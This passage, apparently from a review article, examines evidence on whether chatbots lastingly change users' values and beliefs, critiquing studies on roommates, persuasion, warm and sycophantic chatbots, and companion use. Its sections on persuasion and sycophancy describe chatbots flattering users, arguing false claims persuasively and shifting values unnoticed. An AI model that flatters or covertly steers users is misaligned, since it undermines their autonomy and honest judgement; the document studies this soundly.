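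Rich students with poor classmates became more generous and egalitarian, discriminated less against poor children, and were more willing to socialise with them. Rao measured these outcomes partly through experiments, so the findings do not rely only on the children's own reports. The effects on rich students' academic results were mixed and modest overall. No lottery decided which children had poor classmates, so the comparison assumes that no other change affected only the new intakes, such as a change in the kind of rich family that applied. The children were still at school together, so the study does not show whether they remained more generous after they left.

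A lottery in Pakistan comes closer to testing lasting change in adults. More people apply to make the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, than the government has places for, so it draws names. The economists David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer surveyed more than 1,600 applicants for the 2006 pilgrimage, several months after the pilgrims returned. Those who won a place prayed and fasted more than unsuccessful applicants did. They also believed more strongly in equality and harmony among ethnic groups and Islamic sects, and had more favourable views of educating and employing women. They were no more hostile to non-Muslims, and believed more strongly in harmony between religions.

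Clingingsmith and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to meeting Muslims from around the world. This is plausible, but the pilgrims also travelled abroad, took part in intense rituals and came home with a new religious status, and comparing lottery winners with losers can't separate the effects of these experiences. The results are also self-reported, and someone who has just made the Hajj may feel pressure to sound devout and tolerant. Even so, the study suggests that an intense experience lasting a few weeks can change broad social attitudes for months.

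### When the Air Force Academy designed the groups

Assigning people to peers who are expected to help them can backfire. Scott Carrell, Bruce Sacerdote and James West tried this kind of assignment at the US Air Force Academy, where new cadets live and study in squadrons. Data from earlier cohorts, whom the academy had assigned at random, suggested that the weakest students would earn better grades alongside more high achievers. The researchers placed half of the new cadets in squadrons designed to put weak and strong students together, and assigned the other half at random. The weakest students in the designed squadrons earned lower grades than those in the random ones.

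The likely reason is that squadrons do not determine friendships. As Chan, Estrada and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data*, the cadets sorted themselves into friendship groups of similar ability. In a squadron with many weak students, each had plenty of other weak students to befriend and could avoid the strong students who were supposed to help. The earlier estimates may have been correct for ordinary squadrons, but the new arrangement changed who spent time with whom.

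A company that acted on the average result of a chatbot trial could make the same mistake. Suppose people become more patient when researchers assign them a challenging chatbot, and the company then makes its own chatbot more challenging. Users who dislike it could switch to a rival, talk to it less or tell it to agree with them. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of people preferred an agreeable chatbot when they could choose. The change would then mainly benefit people who were willing to be challenged.

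Chan and colleagues propose a way to study companions that people choose after random assignment. In their example, teachers in Hong Kong assigned students to seats, and the students then chose study partners. The researchers use the assigned seatmates as an instrument for the chosen partners, and find that study partners substantially raised each other's maths scores. The method assumes that seatmates affect a student's score only through the study partnerships that form. This is a strong assumption, because students can also learn from neighbours, or be distracted by them, without studying with them.

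### How far wrong comparisons go without an experiment

Many studies of long-term chatbot users lack random assignment, so it helps to know how large their errors might be. In 2009, Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan studied how a mobile app spread among 27 million users of an instant messaging network. They matched people whose friends had adopted the app with similar people whose friends had not, and concluded that simpler methods overstated influence by 300% to 700%. But their own estimate could also have been too high if friends were alike in ways the data did not record, and they had no experiment to check it against.

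*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) used an experiment in which Facebook had randomly hidden some posts where people's friends shared a link. People who saw such a post shared the link themselves 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% when Facebook hid the post, so seeing it made sharing 6.8 times as likely. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with ordinary users who had not seen a friend share the link, as an observational study would, and tried adjusting for different information.

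| Information adjusted for | Estimated effect on sharing | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times as likely | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 times | 231% |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 times | 195% |
| The same, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 times | 29% |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 times | 10% |
| Randomised experiment | 6.8 times | – |

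The last adjustment removed 97% of the bias, and its result was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. Most of the improvement came from adjusting for how often a person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months. In a study of AI companions, the closest equivalent would be a measure of each person's values taken before they started using one. Age, gender and education would probably be much less useful.

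The adjustment may work less well for chatbots than it did for links, because people may take up a companion while their lives are changing, whereas their taste in news websites is fairly steady. Like the injuries of Ogburn's Pat and Lee, a recent divorce could push someone towards a chatbot and also start a change in values that would not show up in earlier scores. Eckles and Bakshy themselves urge caution about studies of rare or new behaviours.

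The size of the bias depends on how researchers express the effect, so the 320% figure may not apply to studies of chatbots. Seeing a friend's post raised the chance of sharing a link by 0.111 percentage points in the experiment and appeared to raise it by 0.126 points in the unadjusted comparison, an overestimate of only 13%. The ratio was overestimated by much more because people rarely share a link that no friend has shown them, and a small error in that low baseline changes the ratio a lot.

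### Plausible effects for chatbots

Roommate lotteries compare students who have different kinds of roommates, because universities do not randomly assign some students to live alone. They are therefore a benchmark for the disposition effect, which is the effect of having one kind of chatbot rather than another, and not for the effect of having a chatbot at all. The Hajj lottery is closer to a test of access, but a pilgrimage is very different from most people's use of a chatbot.

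The roommate studies suggest that a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations after several months would be unsurprising, and that it could disappear once people stopped using the chatbot. A difference of 0.5 in a broad value would be remarkable, and supporting it would require far more than 35 people. Narrow attitudes might shift more, particularly if the chatbot expressed a strong view on a subject the user had rarely thought about.

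A chatbot could have more influence than a roommate because people talk to it more intimately and may do so for years. Closeness seems to increase influence. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* cites a study in which binge drinking spread more between roommates who considered themselves best friends, although drinking together may have made them close. A chatbot can also argue for the same view every evening, which a roommate with exams and other friends is unlikely to do.

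However, roommates also influence each other through what they do together. Gomez and Pietryka suggest that a student might go along when a roommate goes to vote, or might feel pressure to vote after learning that the roommate had voted. A chatbot can remind someone about an election but cannot go with them to vote. It may also mirror the user's views, which would weaken its influence, whereas a conservative student's liberal roommate usually remains liberal.

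Users can also leave a chatbot much more easily than students can leave a roommate. The university in Boisjoly and colleagues' study barred nearly all room changes for the first six weeks, and fewer than 5% of students changed roommates during the first year, so students spent months with people they might never have chosen. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it on the first evening, and people may be quickest to drop the chatbots most likely to challenge their values.

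## Short experiments on moral judgements, values and beliefs

Most experiments on chatbot influence last for a single conversation. Because few participants drop out and researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots, these experiments can show convincingly that a conversation changed people's answers. To learn whether the change lasts, researchers have to ask the same people again later.

### Value priorities after ten minutes

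*Deflecting the Value Compass* put 200 American adults through three rounds. In each round they read a real dilemma from an online advice forum, wrote advice and filled in a third of the PVQ-RR. The dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to other people. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

In the second round, three-quarters of the participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think but not to recommend anything or argue for any value. In the same chat window, the other participants read a fixed text of about 350 words, which an AI had compiled from the three models' summaries of the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

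The main outcome was personal focus, which is the importance a person gives to openness to change and self-enhancement minus the importance they give to conservation and self-transcendence. *Deflecting the Value Compass* defines the effect of each chatbot as a difference in changes:

effect = (chatbot group's later score − its first score) − (reading group's later score − its first score)

Subtracting each group's first score removes differences that existed at the start. Subtracting the reading group's change then removes the effects of reading dilemmas, writing advice and answering questions about values several times in half an hour.

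Immediately after the conversation, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the reading group, 0.38 more in the Claude group and 0.31 more in the Gemini group. These differences correspond to d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, based on the first-round standard deviation of 0.84. Personal focus rose mainly because participants attached more importance to success and power. Concern for others declined little in their uncentred ratings.

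This comparison isolates the effect of conversation rather than the effect of AI, because both groups read text written by AI and any influence it had on both cancels out. The chatbot groups also spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second round, and people who spent that time thinking alone or talking to a friend might have shifted in the same way. The experiment therefore measures neither the access effect nor the replacement effect.

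By the end of the third round, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. About a third of this narrowing happened because the reading group's personal focus kept rising. The chatbot groups' scores fell but stayed above their starting levels, so without a control group, part of the effect might have appeared to last.

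The third-round differences were near zero, but they are too imprecise to rule out a lasting effect. The p-values for the immediate effects imply a standard error of about 0.13 points, and the third-round standard error should be similar because those estimates come from the same people and the same statistical model. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the largest third-round difference runs from about −0.18 to +0.34 points, which includes an effect as large as Gemini's immediate one. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a lasting effect only if that effect was at least 0.37 points (d = 0.44). At least some of the immediate effect faded, since scores in all three chatbot groups fell significantly between the second and third rounds.

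It is also unclear why the effect faded. The third round took only about six minutes, but it introduced a new dilemma, which may have drawn people's attention to different values. If so, the shift might return whenever someone discusses a similar problem with a chatbot.

In the third round, value profiles did vary less from person to person in the ChatGPT and Gemini groups, relative to the reading group. People differed less in how sharply they separated the values they cared about from the rest, but they had not moved toward the same ranking of values. A shared chatbot could cause this kind of narrowing. However, about half of the contrast arose because the reading group became more varied, and it is odd that the narrowing appeared only after the average shift had faded. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

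### Moral judgements and regression to the mean

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* tested chatbots that tried to change people's minds. The 53 participants, young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one event, a teacher hit a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. For four events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to shift the rating. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight events again.

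| Average rating | Before the chat | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot appears to have moved people's ratings in both directions, with lasting effect. But regression to the mean alone could have produced changes in the same directions, because the chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. The neutral ratings look stable partly because they average high and low ratings together, so downward and upward drifts cancel out.

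The study's main measure, a persuasion index, has the same problem. It divides the change in a rating by the initial rating. When the chatbot was trying to persuade, any movement in its direction counted as positive. In the neutral condition, which had no such direction, every rise counted as positive and every fall as negative.

Suppose that nobody is persuaded of anything, and that a rating of 3 drifts up to 4 while a rating of 7 drifts down to 6. In the persuasion condition, both changes count as successes, and the average index is

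(1/3 + 1/7) / 2 = 0.24

In the neutral condition, the fall counts against the rise, and the average is

(1/3 − 1/7) / 2 = 0.10

The chatbot would seem to have persuaded people even though the ratings changed identically in both conditions. In the actual study, the index at two weeks was 0.158 in the persuasion condition and 0.030 in the neutral one. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.043), and the index exaggerates it by an unknown amount.

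The researchers checked for this danger by splitting the neutral ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below 5, then comparing each set with the persuasion ratings that had started on the same side. Immediately after the chat, ratings had changed significantly more in the persuasion condition, both for leniency (p = 0.045) and for strictness (p = 0.008). Neither set of neutral ratings had changed detectably. The immediate effect therefore remains after this check, although the result for leniency is close to the usual 0.05 threshold.

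The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers interpret this as regression in the neutral condition and persistence in the other. But the fall also narrowed the gap between the two conditions. Perhaps participants remembered their first answer five minutes later and repeated it, but had forgotten it after two weeks, so the drift appeared only then.

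To show a lasting effect, ratings must fall further from the first rating to the third in the persuasion condition than in the neutral condition. The check compares the first rating with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. In the persuasion condition, high ratings fell by 0.67 points overall. If similarly high ratings in the neutral condition fell by 0.5 points, the chatbot's lasting effect would be only 0.17 points. The paper reports the p-value for the fall in the neutral condition but not its size, so readers cannot calculate the actual effect.

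Choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would have solved the problem. Suppose everyone starts at 7, ratings drift down by 0.5 regardless of what the chatbot says, and the chatbot moves people by 0.4 in whichever direction it argues. Ratings would fall by 0.9 among people who heard the case for leniency and by 0.1 among those who heard the case for strictness. The drift is the same in both groups, so the gap of 0.8 is due entirely to the chatbot. The researchers would only have had to leave out ratings at the ends of the scale, which cannot move further in one direction.

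Thinking harder about a teacher with a ruler might also make an extreme judgement more moderate, even if the chatbot took no side, and only the persuasion condition gave people five minutes to think about the event. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have dealt with this possible explanation. The study did so only when the first rating was exactly 5, and it does not analyse those ratings separately.

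The changes also seem to have been narrow. Participants said how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, and at two weeks the persuasion index for punishment did not differ detectably between conditions. If someone's values had changed, their views on punishment would probably have changed too.

### Beliefs and political opinions months later

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 had reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later. Many people had assumed that evidence could not change believers' minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer paper by Costello and others in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories, and a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which conversations with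 AI shifted voters' preferences.

The largest experiments concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, most of them for several minutes. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, regardless of the participant's own view. They compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation, so regression to the mean cannot explain the effects.

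GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with it was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and for the newer GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. This fits the finding of *Deflecting the Value Compass* that conversation has an effect that reading does not. One month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Giving the models information about the participant added only about 0.4 points on average. This doesn't show that a companion's knowledge of its user matters little, because these models had at most a short statement of the person's view and some demographic and political details, far less than a companion learns in months of private conversation.

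The 2026 study followed people for longer. In its experiments on opinions, AI models and human persuaders, including world champion debaters, argued for positions on ten British policy issues. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, apparently because it could supply more information in the same conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so a belief that lasts is not necessarily better informed.

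In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, which gave them more freedom in how they analysed it, but they used the same statistical models as before.

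About a seventh of the AI's effect therefore lasted for most of a year. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that participants who were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep doing so for months. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

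Together, the two studies suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only 1% would be left after five months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that a follow-up after two weeks or a month cannot establish how much of the effect will remain after a year.

These results do not conflict with the rapid fading of value priorities. A seventh of the ChatGPT group's effect would be d = 0.07, and detecting a difference that small in a simple comparison takes roughly 3,000 people in each group, not 50. The two kinds of change may also really differ in how long they last. Someone who learns a striking fact about immigration can remember it months later, whereas a chatbot that draws attention to someone's career for ten minutes may leave nothing to remember.

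### Writing with a biased assistant

People also use chatbots to write, and may adopt views this way that they would have questioned in a debate. If the woman in the opening example asks her chatbot to help with a message to a friend, it might suggest the phrase "I need to protect my energy". She may accept it because it sounds good, then come to see the friendship as a drain on her energy.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported in 2026 that biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass*, most participants did not realise that the assistant had influenced them, and warnings did not reduce the effect. The same suggestions shifted attitudes more when they came from an interactive assistant than when they appeared as fixed text.

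One possible explanation is that people partly infer what they believe from what they have said. Psychologists have found that people who tailor a message to an audience later remember its subject in a way that matches the message. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, participants wrote their own advice once the chatbot was no longer available, and they could not paste text. Their advice still shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. However, the amount of overlap did not explain whose values shifted, so the experiment does not directly support this explanation.

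### Describing oneself more like the chatbot

A chatbot might also change how people see their own personality. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 92 American adults to rate themselves on 20 traits, talk to GPT-4o for five to fifteen minutes, and rate themselves again. The researchers randomly assigned half to discuss personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half to discuss impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

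GPT-4o rated itself on the same traits 100 times, and the researchers averaged its answers. For each participant, they then added up the gaps between the person's ratings and the chatbot's:

distance = |person's trait 1 − chatbot's trait 1| + … + |person's trait 20 − chatbot's trait 20|

With each trait scored from 0 to 1, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83 among people who discussed personal topics. Spread over 20 traits, that is a drop of about 1.8 points per trait on a 100-point scale, from an initial gap of about 21. The drop among people who discussed impersonal topics, about 0.8 points per trait, was not statistically significant.

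Only the difference between these two changes, about one point per trait, comes from random assignment. It was statistically significant (p = 0.026), which shows that the topic mattered but not that GPT-4o's personality was the cause, because everyone talked to the same chatbot with the same personality. Twelve of the traits were positive and eight were negative, and a helpful chatbot probably rates itself favourably. If talking about their dreams put people in a good mood, they might have rated themselves more favourably too, and so moved closer to GPT-4o without taking on any of its traits.

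A better test would be to randomly assign people to a cheerful or a reserved chatbot, then check whether each group moved toward its chatbot's personality. Even then, a change of a few minutes in how people describe themselves would not be a change in character. Li and colleagues call their finding a short-term shift, although they think it could persist and accumulate.

They also found that participants who discussed personal topics became more alike, with the average distance between two participants falling by about 5%. The statistical test treats all 1,035 pairs as independent, although they involve only 46 people, so it overstates how certain this result is.

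Most people did not notice these changes. Of the 46 participants who discussed personal topics, 33 said that their view of themselves had not changed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their values shifted. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found that participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and concludes from this that they were unaware of the chatbot's influence. This evidence is weaker, since people can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to persuade them. Still, users' own reports seem to be a poor measure of whether a chatbot has changed them.

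### From one conversation to hundreds

Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations in a year does not give a plausible estimate of the effect over that year. If ChatGPT raised personal focus by 0.43 points every evening, the average participant would pass the top of the scale in about two weeks.

One reason that multiplication fails is decay. Suppose that each evening's conversation adds 1 point to the woman's belief that her friends ask too much of her, and that a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next evening. After n evenings, the total is

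1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

| Share surviving until the next evening | Total shift after a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 point |
| 50% | 2 points |
| 90% | 10 points |
| 97% | 33 points |
| 100% | 365 points |

The cumulative effect of repeated conversations depends almost entirely on how much of the shift in opinion lasts from one day to the next. If GPT-4o's effect on political opinions faded at a steady rate, 40% remaining after a month would mean that about 97% remained from each day to the next. If most of the loss happened on the first night instead, the cumulative effect would be different. A single follow-up a month later cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

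Decay cannot be the only limit on the total effect, however. GPT-4o's first conversation moved opinions by about 10 points. If 97% of the effect remained after each day, a year of equally effective daily conversations would move someone by about 330 points on a 100-point scale. Later conversations must therefore have less effect than the first. A user's view has less room to move as it approaches the chatbot's, and the chatbot also runs out of new things to say. If persuasion depends on supplying new information, as the political experiments suggest, the tenth conversation on the same subject should have much less effect than the first.

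People may also start to resist, because they might tire of being lectured or dismiss arguments that come from a machine. There is little sign so far that they dismiss arguments for that reason. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But that research does not show how people react to a chatbot that presses the same point every night.

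Other factors could make a year of conversations more influential than the experiments suggest. Repetition might slow forgetting, as it does when people learn a language. A user who acts on a new belief may also change her life in ways that sustain it. If the woman stops calling a friend because the chatbot has convinced her that the friendship is one-sided, the friend may stop calling too, which would seem to prove the chatbot right. Participants in the political experiments were also talking to a stranger, whereas a user may have confided in her companion for months.

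Multiplication also assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction. The persuasive chatbots did so because researchers had given them a position to defend. A companion that sides with the user against her friend on Monday and encourages her to apologise on Thursday might have no net effect, however persuasive it is each time. In the value priorities experiment, however, three different chatbots moved people in the same direction without being told to. If that happens in most conversations about personal decisions, the effects would not cancel out.

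Such a shift could affect how someone lives even if it doesn't accumulate. Suppose that the woman asks the chatbot for advice every time a friend invites her somewhere, and that for the next ten minutes she gives her own interests a little more weight than usual. She may turn down a few more invitations over the year. A questionnaire given at the end of the year, when she hasn't just used the chatbot, could still show no change in her values.

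## Trials that lasted weeks

Some researchers have had people talk to a chatbot repeatedly, for five days to three months, and measured the effects, so they don't have to guess how the effects of single conversations add up or fade. The conclusions a trial can support depend on what the researchers randomized, which may be the chatbot's disposition, the mode and topic of conversation, whether people get a chatbot at all, or whether existing users have to give theirs up.

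### Warm and cold chatbots

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot, which differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship with the user. The warmest joked, described feelings and experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

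Kirk and colleagues set the level with a steering vector. While a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers used about 16,000 examples of warm and cold replies to train one more list, v. Adding v to the model's own numbers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely:

steered numbers = original numbers + λ·v

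They set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model (Meta's Llama 3.1) behaves as usual.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a different style partway through a conversation. Models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Participants with a cold chatbot were therefore likely to keep one, however they talked to it.

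Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the warm chatbots' effects may therefore come from their agreeing with users rather than from their warmth.

Most results compare people at the two warm levels with people at the two cold levels. After four weeks, the warm group scored 4.93 points higher on a 100-point scale of belief that AI systems are really conscious. The scale combined several questions, such as whether AI can feel emotions and whether insults upset it. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

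This is a belief rather than a value, but it could affect how people think they should treat AI. Kirk and colleagues measured it only at the end of the month. Because they assigned the chatbots at random, they could still show that the chatbots caused the gap. But without an earlier measurement, they could not tell whether warm chatbots strengthened the belief, cold ones weakened it, or both.

In a parallel study, 1,506 other people talked to one of the same chatbots in a single session and answered the questions about consciousness roughly a month later. The gap between the warm and cold chatbots was 0.88 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing people's beliefs about AI in general takes repeated conversations.

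The timing of the questions could also explain the results. People in the month-long trial answered them in the same session as their last conversation, while people in the single-session study had not talked to the chatbot for weeks. A single conversation might also have produced a five-point gap that faded within days. To test this, researchers could have some people talk to the chatbot for a month and then wait another month before answering.

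The warm group also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46), after adjustment for their initial answers. In the single-session study, the difference was 1.29 points, again indistinguishable from zero, but the same timing problem applies.

The warm chatbots lost much of their appeal. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. An experiment with a single conversation would have overstated how much people enjoy a warm chatbot over a month.

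Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% said goodbye. Moderately warm chatbots received the most goodbyes, but the coldest ones also received many, so the warm and cold groups did not differ detectably overall. Some participants may have said goodbye only out of politeness.

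The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye after one session. The researchers randomly assigned people to warm or cold chatbots within each study, but not to one study or the other. Although both studies recruited from the same pool of volunteers, people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may have been fonder of chatbots to begin with.

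The warm and cold groups finished the month with almost identical emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and similar social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small differences between the groups. The trial does not show that chatbots are harmless, because it had no comparison group without one.

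### Agreeable and challenging chatbots

In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much a chatbot agreed with participants, and found that people with a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions (d = 0.20). Participants had twelve conversations about situations where they might be doing something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic chatbot supported them, the neutral one offered several perspectives, and the challenging one questioned their reasoning. Because language models tend to agree with people, the researchers used a second step to remove any leftover praise from the neutral chatbot's replies.

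The effect on satisfaction is the difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups, so it could mean that the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it. The trial's group with no chatbot can't settle this, because it took only the first and last surveys, and the questions about satisfaction were in the surveys between them. Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome, not one of the four main ones, so the result particularly needs replication.

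One of the main outcomes was intellectual humility, which many philosophers would count as part of character. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ detectably (d = 0.01). With about 340 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval should run from roughly −0.14 to 0.16. A large effect within three weeks is therefore unlikely, but an effect of 0.1, about the size of a roommate's influence on grades, is still possible. Participants also rated their own humility, which is a weak way to measure it.

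The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, yet people with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood as the weeks passed. A companion with a memory might have a stronger effect, because it could draw on what the user had told it over months, or a weaker one, if it pointed out that the user's account of a quarrel had changed since last week.

In a separate experiment, 500 other people briefly tried all three chatbots and chose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. They did not go on to spend three weeks with their chosen chatbot, so it is unclear whether sycophancy has more effect on people who seek it out than on people who receive it by chance.

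### What the chatbot knows about its user

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, randomised what information a chatbot was given about its user. The trial lasted only five days, and its 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, another's received summaries of them, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire that all participants had filled in beforehand.

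Personalisation had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the chatbot or how much they thought they had told it. Closeness increased at a similar rate in all three groups, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but everyone had a chatbot, so there was no group without one to compare against. People may have become more comfortable with the daily task.

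The participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking other people for advice. Over the five days, comfort fell in the groups whose chatbot had no information or had a memory, but not in the group whose chatbot had a profile. Compared with the no-information group, the profile group ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts. The corresponding difference for friends was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a file of facts about its user seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser. They seem to have come up with this explanation after seeing the results.

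By the end, participants were more likely to agree that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. These are judgements about how people should live, so they are closer to values than most of the outcomes in these trials. However, this change was also measured without a control group. In the randomised comparison, by contrast, people with a personalised chatbot ended up less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than people without one.

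On the first day, users in the memory group were already less inclined to take their chatbot's advice than users in the no-information group (d = −0.35), although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues think this may be because they had given the memory group's chatbot extra instructions about personalising its replies.

Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether chatbots could remember earlier conversations, for four weeks, and found few effects. People whose chatbot had memory saw it as slightly more of a friend, but they did not like it more, and their psychosocial health was no better. Users thought warm chatbots remembered more than cold ones, even when the warm chatbots had no memory.

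Information about the user may matter more for what people do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau et al., 2025) studied 2,302 British adults, some of whom had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. Of those who did, 75% later reported following its advice, and the rate was higher when the chatbot had detailed information about them. Acting on advice is one way a single conversation could have lasting consequences, although some people would have done the same anyway. After two to three weeks, the well-being of people who had discussed these topics did not differ detectably from that of a control group.

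### How selection returns inside a randomised trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 participants to nine groups, which combined a mode of conversation (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). After four weeks, the researchers detected no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

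Kirk and colleagues also randomised the topic, and did find a small effect. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated British politics (0.06 standard deviations, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). The two results are compatible, because Fang and colleagues had only about 330 people for each type of conversation, a third as many as Kirk and colleagues, and could easily have missed such a small difference.

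Fang and colleagues' trial randomly assigned the mode and topic of conversations, but not how long people talked. The link they found between heavier use and worse outcomes therefore does not establish that heavier use caused those outcomes.

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone. A trial gives 500 people a text version and 500 a voice version, and everyone starts equally lonely. In each group, 100 people then have a bad month, perhaps because they lose a job or a partner. They become 10 points lonelier and talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day. The other 400 stay as lonely as they were and talk to it for 5 minutes a day.

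| Group | Share having a bad month | Average change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 20% | +2 |
| Voice | 20% | +2 |
| Heavy users | 100% | +10 |
| Light users | 0% | 0 |

Random assignment spread the bad months evenly between text and voice, so comparing those two groups gives the correct effect, zero. Comparing heavy with light users gives a false effect of 10 points. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial would not remove this error, because everyone had the same score until the bad months began.

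Heavier use could still be harmful. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by limiting some people to 5 minutes a day and asking others to talk for 30. None of the trials described here did this.

The same problem affects attempts to explain why a chatbot had an effect. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that 41% of the difference in social satisfaction arose because people with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by other people. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, but other things in people's lives could also affect how well understood they felt. For example, a quarrel with a partner could make someone feel misunderstood and less satisfied with their social life, whichever chatbot they were using.

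### A chatbot, a game or another person

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants submitted time-stamped screenshots as proof, and those who completed the trial did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

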